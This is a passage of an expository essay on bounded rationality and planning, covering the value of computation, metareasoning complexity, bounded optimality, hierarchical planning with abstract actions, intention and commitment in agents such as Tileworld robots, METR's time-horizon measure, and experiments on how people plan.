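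Whether an option is worth thinking about also depends on the alternatives. Suppose the student is considering three jobs. Job 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, job 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and job 3 has a known value. She can discover what job 1 or job 2 is really worth by thinking about it, with a deduction of 0.2 for each job she thinks about. The table uses numbers from Hay and colleagues' example and shows the value she can expect, after deductions, if she continues in the best way.

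| Value of job 3 | She decides at once | She thinks about job 1 first | She thinks about job 2 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

She should start with job 1 if job 3 is worth 0 and with job 2 if job 3 is worth 1, so she can't give each question a fixed score and work down the list.

### Deciding how long to decide

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation. Before an agent decides whether to think about an option, it may have to decide whether that decision is worth thinking about, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian point out that Type II rationality, on the most natural reading, requires the best series of computations for each decision without counting the effort of selecting them.

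Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, include this effort. They look for the best way to divide an agent's time between solving a problem and working out how to solve it. Suppose the student has an hour for an exam. Without a plan she earns one point a minute, and each minute of planning raises that rate by 0.05. If she plans for m minutes, she scores

(1 + 0.05m) × (60 − m),

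which is highest when m is 20. She then scores 80 points instead of 60. But somebody has to work out that 20 minutes is best, so this only moves the regress up a level.

An agent deciding what to do can also ask how to decide, how to decide how to decide, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman showed in 1991 that, under certain conditions, this regress converges, so that adding another level changes nothing. Economists can then describe the agent as choosing optimally, given how it perceives its options and its own ability to compute. This lets them model the agent consistently, but it doesn't tell the agent how to work through the levels. In practice, people end the regress with a rule they don't question, such as never spending more than a minute on what to have for lunch.

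Even one level of metareasoning can be hard. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (2003), Conitzer and Sandholm imagine a newspaper company that has to plan its delivery routes in three cities overnight. Its computer can improve the routes in any of them, and the company knows exactly how much it would save in each city after any number of hours. With five hours, its best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it can save 4 by spending all of them on the third. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that problems of this kind are NP-complete by showing that a fast method for solving them would also solve the knapsack problem. The problem becomes tractable if each extra hour spent on a city saves less than the one before, but many methods don't meet this condition because they need time to set up before they save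 anything.

Another difficulty is that an agent is uncertain what its thinking will reveal. Conitzer and Sandholm describe a robot that can dig at one of three sites. It has a 1/8 chance of finding gold worth 5 at the first, a 1/2 chance of finding silver worth 3 at the second, and a 1/2 chance of finding copper worth 2 at the third. Not digging is worth 1. Testing for silver takes three hours, and testing for gold or copper takes two. The gold test is sometimes wrong.

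If the robot has five hours, it should test for silver first, then for gold if there is silver or for copper if there isn't. This raises its expected result from 1.5 to about 2.3. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first test in such problems is NP-hard, even if the agent can test each option only once and every test shows a value of −1 or 1. In general, choosing tests to determine the state of the world is PSPACE-hard.

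Metareasoning, or deciding when to stop and think, isn't always harder than the planning it controls. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) proves that for one class of Markov decision processes, metareasoning is P-complete, just like the planning itself, if the agent uses a fixed, fast planning program.

### How long a language model should think

Programmers now face the same question with large language models, which can write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Longer reasoning takes more time and money and doesn't always improve the answer. In 2024 Nicolò De Sabbata, Theodore Sumers and Thomas Griffiths trained models with a reward based on the value of computation, which was how much the reasoning improved the answer minus a penalty for its length. The trained models produced 20 to 37 percent less text than models using standard methods and performed about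 as well. Most of the metareasoning took place during training, so the models didn't have to calculate the value of each step as they wrote.

*Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) applies the same cost-benefit comparison to software agents that operate other programs through a graphical interface. These agents have to decide how long to reason and when to use a tool, gather more evidence or check a result. The paper doesn't count every use of a tool as a computation, because a tool can click on things as well as return information. The simple formula for the value of a computation leaves out the effects of clicking, since it rests on the assumption that thinking changes only what the agent knows.

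### Bounded optimality

Another way to avoid the regress is to judge an agent's whole program instead of each decision it makes. Russell and Subramanian call a program bounded-optimal if no other program that the agent's machine can run does better in a given set of environments.

They compare this with perfect rationality in terms of agent functions, which are the same thing as policies. Let V(f, E) be the expected utility of following the agent function f in the set of environments E. A perfectly rational agent has the function

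f* = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f.

A bounded-optimal agent with the machine M has the program

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what the machine actually does, including any delays. Delays matter in chess, where a program that would find the best move by searching to the end of the game might lose on time long before it finished. Russell and Subramanian call such a program calculatively rational because it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started, though they say it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

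A machine with limited memory can run only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must be the best. Bounded optimality therefore never requires anything the machine can't do. It also doesn't lead to a regress, because a bounded-optimal program uses metareasoning only if programs that do so get better results.

Choosing among programs instead of actions can change what is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated. If perfectly rational players know that they will play 100 rounds, they will defect in the last. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning leads them to defect in every earlier round. But a machine with too little memory to count to 100 can't identify the last round. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that when both players are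 machines with sufficiently limited memory, they can cooperate nearly all the time, and neither would gain by switching to another program it could run.

### A machine that sorts letters

Russell and Subramanian's main example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sorts them into bins. When the next letter arrives, the machine has to sort the current one using its best answer so far, or reject it if it has no answer.

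Suppose the machine has two reading methods, one that takes 2 seconds and is right 60 percent of the time, and another that takes 6 seconds and is right 90 percent of the time. The best program depends on when the next letter arrives.

| Arrival of the next letter | Best program | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| After exactly 5 seconds | fast method | 60% |
| After exactly 7 seconds | slow method | 90% |
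| At any time within 10 seconds, with equal chances | fast method, then slow method | 54% |

In the last case, the fast method alone would sort 48 percent of the letters correctly, and the slow one alone 36 percent. If the machine runs both, it has only the fast answer from 2 to 8 seconds and the slow answer after that, so it sorts 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 54 percent correctly. None of these programs chooses the bin as soon as the letter arrives, as a perfectly rational sorter would, but each is the best program its machine can run.

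In a simulation, Russell and Subramanian gave the machine 40 methods that took from 1 to 40 seconds. When letters arrived every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of methods did about 7 percent better than the best single method on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became less predictable.

The problem's structure is simple enough that dynamic programming can find the best sequence in roughly a million steps. The machine never needs to run a less accurate method after a more accurate one, which leaves 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, candidate sequences.

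### Matching the best program on a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve with a wider choice of programs. They therefore define a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program l meets it if there are numbers k and n₀ such that, for every program l′ and every n above n₀,

V*(l, kM, n, E) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, E).

Here n measures the complexity of an environment, kM is the machine M running k times as fast, and V* is the lowest value that a program achieves in any environment of complexity n. In sufficiently complex environments, the program only has to match the V* of its best rival while running on a machine k times as fast as the rival's. The same k has to work for every rival and every such level of complexity.

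A designer who can write a good program for any known deadline can also build one that works when the deadline is unknown. She can combine the programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds and so on, and run them in that order on a machine four times as fast. The first five take (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16) / 4 = 7.75 seconds. If an interruption comes after 9 seconds, the machine already has the answer that the original machine would have needed up to 16 seconds to produce. Russell and Subramanian prove that a fourfold increase in speed is always enough to make up for not knowing the deadline.

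A program can be asymptotically bounded optimal even if it is slower than its rivals by a constant factor, but not if it plans by listing every possible sequence. Suppose two programs plan where the student should live each year, with the same deadline. A program that lists every sequence needs twice as long for each added year, so a machine a million times as fast lets it plan only about 20 years further. Even if its machine is k times as fast, for any fixed k, a program that uses dynamic programming will do better on some longer plan.

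The constant k can still matter in practice. A program may meet the definition but be useless because it needs a machine a billion times as fast as its owner's. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the standard is attractive only if k isn't enormous.

### Objections to bounded optimality

Bounded optimality is a definite standard only once we specify the machine and the environments. A person's machine might be her brain alone, her brain with pencil and paper, or her brain with a phone, and the best program for one may be a poor one for another. Russell and Subramanian reply that asymptotically optimal designs should change little over a fairly wide range of speeds, as long as the machine is neither very small nor powerful enough to compute perfect decisions.

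The choice of the set of environments, E, is a more serious difficulty. In the case of the woman who lost the key to her life savings, one program that her brain could run simply types the right 64 characters. If E contains only her actual world, the bounded-optimal program types them, and the standard is as unfair to her as perfect rationality was. If E contains many worlds with different keys, a program with one key built in will fail in nearly all of them, and the best program probably gives up on the savings and looks for other ways to earn money. E must therefore reflect what she knows.

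Even a wide range of environments doesn't entirely remove this problem, because mathematical facts are the same in every world. If the same unsolved puzzle comes up in every environment, the best program may have the answer built in, even though nobody has found it. Bounded optimality accounts for a program's running time and memory, but not for the work of discovering what to put in it.

Finding the best program for an agent's computer could be as hard as finding the best life. Russell and Subramanian note that a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 2²⁶ programs, a number with about 20 million digits. In a year, the ultimate laptop, a hypothetical one-kilogram computer that runs as fast as physics allows, could list only the programs up to 24 bytes long.

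One reply is that an agent can meet the criterion of bounded optimality without knowing that it does. Another is that a good program, unlike a good decision, can be used many times, so a long search for it may be worthwhile. Evolution, training or a designer can also do the search before the agent has to act.

Russell and Subramanian show that learning can come close to the optimum in simple cases like the sorting machine. Suppose each reading method the machine learns is within 0.02 of the best method with the same running time, and its estimate of each method's accuracy is off by at most 0.01. The resulting program then falls short of the optimum by at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04. No comparable guarantee exists for a program that has to run a whole human life.

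A bounded-optimal agent can also act foolishly in a single case. Suppose a program gets the full value of 10 in 99 situations out of 100 and nothing in the other. A check for the rare situation would prevent the failure but slow the program down, reducing the value to 9.8 every time. The program without the check is better because it averages 9.9, but anyone who saw it fail might call it stupid.

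Defenders of bounded optimality can answer as Railton did about Juan, whose character may be the best one to have even if it doesn't always lead to the best act. But then bounded optimality is a standard for programs, and it leaves open whether each of their actions is rational. A designer who cared only about the one rare situation would include the check. Russell and Subramanian observe that bounded optimality and Type II rationality are the same for an agent designed to make a single decision in a single situation.

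### Limited minds and limited information

Psychologists use a similar idea to explain how people think. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, a researcher describes the problem that a mental process solves, the methods that a brain could use and the time and effort each would take. She works out which method is best once time and effort are taken into account, and compares it with what people do. If they differ, she revises her assumptions and repeats the analysis. The approach explains little if she can assume whatever amounts of time and effort fit the behaviour, so she needs separate evidence for them. Experiments on how people plan provide some of this evidence.

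Edward Vul and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 2014 to explain why people often seem to consider only a few possibilities before they decide. Suppose someone has to predict which of two events will happen, and she imagines each with its true probability. If every probability is equally likely, knowing the true one would let her predict correctly 75 percent of the time. If she imagines a single outcome and predicts that, she is right 67 percent of the time. If she imagines three and goes with the majority, she is right 70 percent of the time. The extra thought isn't worth it unless a correct prediction matters a great deal.

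Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, measure an agent's limits in information instead of time. The agent starts with a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x, based on what it knew beforehand. It then changes these to new probabilities P(x) that maximise

Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where U(x) is the utility of x. The second sum measures how much information the agent needs to move from Q to P, and α is its degree of rationality. If option A is worth 10, option B is worth 8, and both start with equal probabilities, an agent with α = 0 chooses A half the time. With α = 0.5 it chooses A 73 percent of the time, and with α = 2, 98 percent.

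Such an agent can choose without comparing all its options. It picks one at random according to Q and accepts it with a probability that rises with its utility. If it rejects the option, it picks another. Ortega and colleagues simulate this with a million options whose utilities range from 0 to 1 and average about a third. With α = 10, an agent would examine about 19 options before accepting one, and its choice would have an average utility of 0.89. It would do just as well with 10⁸⁸⁰⁰ options if the same share of them were good. But the woman with the lost savings would almost certainly never find her key this way if she started with no idea what it was, because only one of the possible keys works.

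## How abstract steps and commitments make long plans possible

Picking options at random works only when good ones are common. In long projects they are extremely rare, since almost no random series of muscle commands would earn anyone a degree. People still finish projects that take years, partly by planning in large steps and partly by committing to a plan so that they don't have to keep asking whether to do something else.

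### Planning a doctorate

Russell's example is a student who wants a doctorate from Berkeley. By his count, doing a PhD involves about a trillion muscle commands, or roughly five years' worth at the maximum rate. AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, looks perhaps fifty moves ahead, further than any human player can. If each step were a round of muscle commands sent every tenth of a second, fifty steps would cover only five seconds. Russell compares planning at this level to writing a novel by wondering whether the first letter should be A, B or C.

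The student instead plans with abstract actions, such as "get a visa", that she could carry out through many different sequences of smaller steps. Her whole plan might be to choose an adviser, get funding, get a visa, go to Berkeley, do some research and write a thesis. If she isn't sure she can get a visa, she breaks that step into choosing a type of visa, collecting the documents and submitting the application.

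She can leave "go to Berkeley" in her plan without deciding yet whether to fly, sail or stow away on a ship. She only has to be sure that at least one way of getting there won't ruin the rest of the plan by taking too much time or money or being too risky. Her brain works out how to move her fingers only when she fills in the form.

### How much work this saves

A plan with 64 yes-or-no steps has 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8×10¹⁹, possible sequences. Considering one per second would take about 585 billion years.

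Now suppose the steps fall into eight blocks of eight. The student first makes one yes-or-no choice about each block, such as whether to pay for her degree with a scholarship or a teaching job. That gives her 2⁸ = 256 combinations. After picking the best, she works out each block separately. Each block has at most 256 possible sequences, so all eight have at most 8 × 256 = 2,048. In total she considers at most 2,304 possibilities, which would take about 38 minutes at one a second.

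Abstract steps reduce the number of possibilities far more for longer plans. If every abstract step divides into ten smaller ones, twelve rounds of division turn "get a doctorate" into a trillion muscle commands, with about 1.1×10¹¹ abstract steps along the way. If each of the ten smaller steps involves a yes-or-no choice, there are 1,024 ways to fill in each abstract step, and about 10¹⁴ possibilities to consider in total. Spread over five years of continuous movement, that is about 700,000 a second, which a computer could easily handle. Without the abstract steps, there would be 2 to the power of a trillion sequences to consider.

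All this assumes that what the student does in one block hardly affects what is best in the others. The assumption fails when blocks share a budget, for example if she has $3,000 to spend on both a flight and a room.

| Option | Cost | Worth to her |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | $2,000 | 9 |
| Flight with two stops | $1,000 | 7 |
| Room near the campus | $2,000 | 12 |
| Room far from the campus | $1,000 | 5 |

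If she makes the two choices separately, she picks the direct flight and the nearby room, which together cost $4,000. If she books the direct flight first, she can afford only the distant room, for a total value of 14. Her best option is the slower flight and the nearby room, for a total value of 19.

She can fix the method because the blocks affect each other only through the money they use. For each block, she lists the best result she could get for each amount she might spend on it. If she has $20,000 for all eight blocks and counts in thousands, each list has 21 entries. To make the lists, she considers the same 2,048 sequences as before, and combining the lists one after another takes 7 × 231 = 1,617 additions. But each additional quantity the blocks share, such as weeks or favours from friends, multiplies the length of the lists. With ten shared quantities of 21 levels each, a single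 list could have about 17 trillion entries.

### Parts that hardly affect each other

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives reasons to expect that many real problems divide into blocks. Simon imagines a well-insulated building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room reach nearly the same temperature within hours, but the rooms take days to even out. For the first few hours, one can predict a room's temperature while ignoring the other rooms. After that, one thermometer in each room is enough to track how temperatures change across the building.

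Simon calls such systems nearly decomposable. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends on them only through a few overall quantities. The student's choice of room likewise depends on how much she spent on travel but not on which seat she booked. Simon admits that hardly any imaginable systems are nearly decomposable, but he finds them throughout nature and society, from molecules to the departments of a firm.

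Simon explains this with a story about two watchmakers, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When the telephone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger group, and joins ten larger groups into a watch, so when he is interrupted he loses only his work on the current group. If there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. This is a rough estimate. An exact calculation gives about 2,000 times, since Tempus needs about 2.3 million attempts to add a part, on average, and Hora about 1,170. Simon concludes that complex things are usually made of stable parts because things built that way are the ones that have had time to form.

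Stable parts help with long plans too. If the student's visa application fails, she can apply again without having to look for a new adviser.

It also helps to know when a part is right before the whole is finished. Simon describes a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A thief would have to try 5×10¹⁹ combinations on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he needs only about 500 tries. The woman who lost the key to her life savings gets no clue when a single character is right, so dividing her problem into blocks would not help her.

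### Abstract actions in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards which actions to take. In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced a standard way to add abstract actions, which they call options. Each option has three parts: the situations in which the agent can start it, a policy to follow while it lasts, and a rule for when it ends. An option for walking to the door could start anywhere in the room and end at the door.

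The agent can plan with an option as if it were a single action, as long as it can predict where the option will end and how much reward it will collect on the way. In one example, an agent moves around a grid of four rooms joined by doorways and plans by working backwards from its goal. Each round of calculation extends the plan by one square if the agent plans with single steps, but by a whole room if it has options for walking to the doorways.

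Adding options never prevents an agent from following the best policy as long as it can still choose single steps, but an agent that can choose only options may be unable to follow that policy.

### Proving that a plan will work

To rely on an abstract plan, an agent needs an accurate description of what each step can achieve. Suppose the student could reach Berkeley on Monday with $1,000 left, or on Thursday with $2,000 left. If her notes list "can arrive on Monday" and "can arrive with $2,000" as separate facts, she may plan to keep a Monday appointment and pay a $2,000 deposit, even though she can't do both.

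Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe proposed a solution in 2007, which they call angelic semantics. They describe an abstract plan by the set of all situations that the agent could reach by carrying it out in one way or another. The plan works if at least one of these situations meets the goal, because the agent itself will choose how to carry it out. ("Angelic" means that the open choices will go in the agent's favour, as if an angel made them.)

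Calculating the exact set is often too hard, so the planner uses two approximations. An optimistic one may include situations that the agent can't reach, and a pessimistic one may leave out some that it can. If even the optimistic set contains no situation that meets the goal, the plan can't work, so the planner discards it. If the pessimistic set contains one, the plan is certain to work, and the planner can adopt it before filling in any details. Otherwise, the planner fills in one of the steps and checks again.

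Marthi, Russell and Wolfe later added costs, so a planner can also prove that an abstract plan is the best one. The student could use this method to find the cheapest way to Berkeley.

| Route | Costs at least | She can certainly do it for |
|---|---|---|
| Fly direct | $600 | $1,100 |
| Fly to Canada and take a bus | $900 | $1,500 |
| Sail | $2,500 | $4,000 |

She can rule out sailing without looking up any ships, because even the cheapest voyage costs more than a flight she is sure to get. She then looks more closely at direct flights and finds one for $800, which rules out going through Canada. She now knows a direct flight is cheapest, without working out the details of the other routes.

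Vega-Brown and Roy (2018), in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*, prove that this kind of elimination never discards the best plan if the limits on cost are correct and the planner divides abstract steps without leaving anything out. When it divides a step into more specific versions, those versions must together cover every detailed way of carrying out the step. They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to find the switches that opened the doors in its way. The number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of doors, but the method found nearly optimal plans in problems with 10¹³ situations.

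Even if an abstract plan works, the agent might fill in one step in a way that makes a later step impossible. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) proves that this can't happen if the abstract description is sound, which means roughly that it correctly predicts the relevant results of every way of carrying out each step. The planner can then fill in the steps one by one without having to revise earlier ones. A description of the student's plan that left out her money wouldn't be sound, because it would allow her to choose both the direct flight and the nearby room, which she can't afford together.

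### The best plan that a hierarchy allows

The best plan an agent can build from a given set of abstract steps may not be the best plan overall. Suppose the student needs a transcript from her old university and a letter from her bank for her visa. For her funding application, she needs another copy of the transcript and a reference from her old employer. Each place is an hour's round trip from her home. If she plans "get a visa" and "get funding" separately, each step takes two trips, or four hours in total. She could save an hour by collecting both copies of the transcript at once, but she can't find that plan by planning each step separately.

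Researchers call a plan hierarchically optimal if it is the best one that the hierarchy of abstract steps allows. *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning*, a Berkeley thesis, presents a program that finds such plans exponentially faster than earlier programs. Vega-Brown and Roy criticise this standard because a plan outside the hierarchy may be better. Their method can find the best plan overall, but only if the hierarchy includes every possible plan.

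Some planners use a weaker standard, which Thomas Dietterich named recursive optimality in 2000. They carry out each abstract step in the way that is best for that step alone. Such a planner leaves a room by the nearest door, even if another door is closer to where it has to go next.

The student can't tell how much longer her hierarchy makes her plan unless she knows something about plans outside it. In this example, visiting three places takes at least three one-hour trips, so her four-hour plan is at most an hour longer than necessary. For a whole life, nobody has a comparable limit on how good the best plan could be.

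### Intentions that rule out options

Planning in large steps leaves an agent with fewer options to compare at once. Committing to a plan also lets it compare options less often, an idea on which the philosopher Michael Bratman based a theory of intention in 1987. If someone intends to go to a meeting at one o'clock, she doesn't keep asking herself whether to go. She works out how to get there, ignores options that would make her miss it, and plans the rest of her day assuming she will attend.

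Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turn the theory into a design for an artificial agent. They argue that thinking takes time, during which the world may change in ways that make the agent's conclusions useless. Their agent gets new options either by working out how to complete its existing plans or by noticing changes around it. A filter removes the options that conflict with its plans, and the agent compares only the rest.

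The filter has to take much less work than comparing the options would. For example, it might check only whether two actions overlap in time. It also helps if plans leave out details that don't matter yet. A plan to spend all one's cash on lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan simply to buy the book, since one could pay by card.

An agent that never changed its plans would fail to respond to emergencies and miss excellent opportunities, so the design includes an override that lets some conflicting options through the filter. Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to replace the picture tube of a faulty display, but finds on arrival that somebody has turned the contrast down. She reconsiders, turns it up and saves the cost of a tube. In another version, she discovers that she could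 repair the old tube. Repair turns out to be slightly better than replacement, but she spends so long deciding that she would have done better to replace the tube straight away.

In a third version, a spare tube on site is slightly better than the one Rosie brought. She doesn't consider it, because doing so would delay her other jobs, so she uses the worse tube. Bratman and colleagues don't count this against her design because, like Russell and Subramanian, they judge a design by how well it does over many cases.

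No override can avoid every mistake. If Rosie reconsiders more readily, she misses fewer opportunities but wastes more time. Suppose reconsidering lowers her utility by 2 and finding a better repair would raise it by 10. Then she should reconsider only if the chance of finding one is above 20 percent. A glance at the contrast knob is worthwhile because it takes almost no time and can change that chance a great deal.

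Pollock's agent also keeps a master plan, but it changes the plan whenever it finds an improvement. Rosie often doesn't look for one.

Commitment can also stop an agent with incomplete preferences from switching from one life to another until the agent is worse off than at the start. If the student gives up a plan only for one she prefers, she will never make the first switch, from the soloist's life to the teacher's.

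### Testing commitment in Tileworld

How firmly an agent should hold to its plans depends on how quickly its world changes. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) presents a simulated world for studying such questions. A robot moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and earns points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear while the robot is thinking or moving.

Suppose a hole is ten moves away and will stay open for 15 units of time. A robot that never reconsiders reaches it after ten units. If another robot spends one unit reconsidering after every move, the hole closes before it arrives. But if the hole closes after two moves, the robot that never reconsiders wastes its remaining eight moves, while the one that reconsiders can turn to a different hole at once.

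In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which finish a plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsider after every step. They varied how quickly the world changed and how long planning took, and measured the share of the available points that each agent won. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering. Cautious agents did better when the world changed quickly and planning took little time. Bold agents scored higher if they gave up a plan once its target disappeared.

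Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld, where the robot also needed fuel and earned more for tiles that matched the shape of the hole. She tested 14 levels of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of 80,000 time units for each combination. The most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change. The difference was largest at intermediate rates and wasn't statistically significant at the slowest or fastest.

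Pollack explains that agents in a slow world have time to reconsider, so they gain little by skipping it. As the world speeds up, the time saved matters more, but so does each opportunity that a committed agent misses. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything. Unlike Kinny and Georgeff, she found no rate of change at which constant reconsideration did better. The two studies used different versions of Tileworld and somewhat different forms of commitment, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Both show that reconsidering at every step can be worse than following a plan that may be out of date.

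### Where abstract steps come from

In 2019 Russell wrote that all existing methods of hierarchical planning relied on people to supply the hierarchy, and that nobody yet understood how a machine could learn one from experience. Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup had already made some progress in 2017 with a method that learns what each option does and when it ends, once somebody has decided how many options there should be. But the learned options often shrank to single steps, or one option took over the whole task. Harb and colleagues later reduced this problem by penalizing the agent for switching between options, much as Rosie loses time by thinking.

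In 2022 Danijar Hafner and colleagues described Director, a program in which one part learns to set goals and another learns to reach them. Director learned its goals from images. Its designers gave it none, but they did decide how often it should set a new one.

Large language models can also divide up tasks. In 2022 Wenlong Huang and colleagues asked such models how to do household chores and got sensible lists of steps, but these often couldn't be carried out as written in a simulated household. Many agents built on newer models write a list of subtasks, work through it and revise it when something fails. Some give subtasks to other copies of the model. Nobody has to write a hierarchy for these agents, but people still supplied much of it, in the sense that the models learned from vast amounts of text explaining how to do things. Further training, which rewards a model for completing tasks,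 may also teach it ways of dividing them that nobody wrote down.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, times people on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains.

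In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about three and a half minutes. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. It published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but said they weren't robust.

The horizon measures the length of the tasks, not how far ahead a model plans. A model might finish a long task by following a good plan, or by trying things quickly and correcting its mistakes. The tasks are also mostly in software, where a model can often check its work by running it.

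A doctorate takes about 10,000 hours, or 625 blocks of 16 hours. If an agent had an even chance of completing each block and had to start over after any failure, it would need about 10¹⁸⁸ attempts on average to finish. If it could recognise a failed block and repeat only that one, it would need about 1,250 attempts at single blocks. This assumes that each new attempt has the same even chance of success, and that the agent can tell whether a block succeeded. In research, it may take years to find out that an early step was wrong.

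## How people plan, and what their choices reveal about their preferences

Nobody knows the best way to do a doctorate, so nobody can measure how far a student's plan falls short of it. Psychologists therefore study planning with small problems that have a known best answer. They also pay participants for points, so they know roughly what the participants want. An observer outside the laboratory knows neither what a person wants nor how well she has planned, and has to infer both from what she does.

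### Near misses in a knapsack

In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight versions of the knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Bossaerts and colleagues give the number of items as 10 to 12. Participants had two attempts at each version, with up to four minutes per attempt, and earned more the closer they came to the best possible value.

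People solving knapsack problems found the best set of items in 37.4 percent of attempts. Random search would have found it about 10 percent of the time. Each version of the problem had an average of 1,381 full knapsacks, meaning sets to which nothing more could be added, and people tried only about 14 sets. The sets they chose were worth 97.4 percent of the best on average. A random full knapsack would have been worth 85.3 percent, so people closed about four fifths of the gap between a random full knapsack and the best one.

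The versions differed in difficulty, which is the number of items a person must choose by some other means before a simple greedy method can complete the best combination. The greedy method keeps adding whichever item offers the most value for its weight. The traveller with $10 to spend misses the best combination if she starts greedily with the boat trip, but finds it if she chooses the concert first and then continues greedily, so her problem has a difficulty of one.

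People succeeded less often as this number rose. Their success rate ranged from 74 percent on the easiest version to 3 percent on the hardest. An earlier experiment with 124 people found the same relation, which makes the small sample less of a worry. Participants typically began greedily and then swapped items, but they rarely removed their early choices, so their first full knapsack strongly influenced their last. Those who found the best set often didn't seem to know it. Of the people who solved a version on their first attempt, 31.2 percent failed on their second.

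Murawski and Bossaerts conclude that decision theory is wrong to assume that people always optimise, and the experiment supports this conclusion. They also suggest that if a problem is intractable, the preferences behind it are effectively incomplete, but this doesn't follow. A participant who missed the best set still preferred more money to less, and would presumably have switched if somebody had shown it to her, so her choice was a poor guide to her preference.

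### The branches people leave out

When one choice leads to another, people can save work by ignoring some possible futures. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost points, and rounds lasted two to eight moves, so the longest had 256 possible sequences. Some moves brought a large loss (70, 100 or 140 points, depending on the group) but could lead to a gain of 140.

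In the first group, a sequence of −70, +140 and −20 would earn 50 points, but someone who stops thinking about it at the −70 never notices the +140 that follows. Huys and colleagues call this pruning. By fitting models to people's choices, they estimated that 40 of the 46 participants were more likely to stop after a large loss than after other moves. Pruning did no harm in the group whose large loss was 140 points, because an equally good sequence always avoided that loss. In the other two groups, people lost points by pruning, but they seemed to do it just as much.

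The evidence for pruning remained after the researchers allowed for participants' dislike of losing points, which seemed to make them weigh a large loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain. Both pruning and a dislike of losses can lead a person to turn down the same 50 points, but an observer needs to distinguish them because a dislike of losses is a preference, while failing to look past a loss is a flaw in planning.

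People also divide such problems into parts. *Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys, Lally and colleagues, 2015) found that people use a task's structure when planning. They still pruned possible sequences of moves within each part, and individuals came to favour their own sequences, which the paper compares to the "options" used in reinforcement learning. *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time* (Daniel, 2015) describes a five-step round in which participants tended to choose a path worth 60 points over the best one, which was worth 70 but would have taken much more calculation to find.

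Low probability, like a large loss, can stop people from looking further ahead. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, participants steered a spaceship through three moves, some with uncertain results. They tended to ignore unlikely results when planning, and older adults planned less far ahead than younger ones.

### Making planning visible

In these experiments, researchers infer people's thoughts from their moves. In 2022 Frederick Callaway and colleagues made the thinking easier to see by hiding the rewards in a web of circles. Participants guided a spider along a path of three circles, each worth −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. Before setting off, they could click on a circle to see its value, but each click took three seconds. The researchers could calculate the best way to click by weighing the value of each computation, here a click, against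 the delay.

In the first experiment, 95 people earned 0.92 points less per round than they could have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have earned by clicking at random. A second experiment, with 298 people, varied where the large rewards and losses could be. When the large rewards and losses were all at the start of the paths, people tended to check the first circle of several paths. When they were all at the end, people tended to follow one path to its end, even if it began with a small loss, before trying another.

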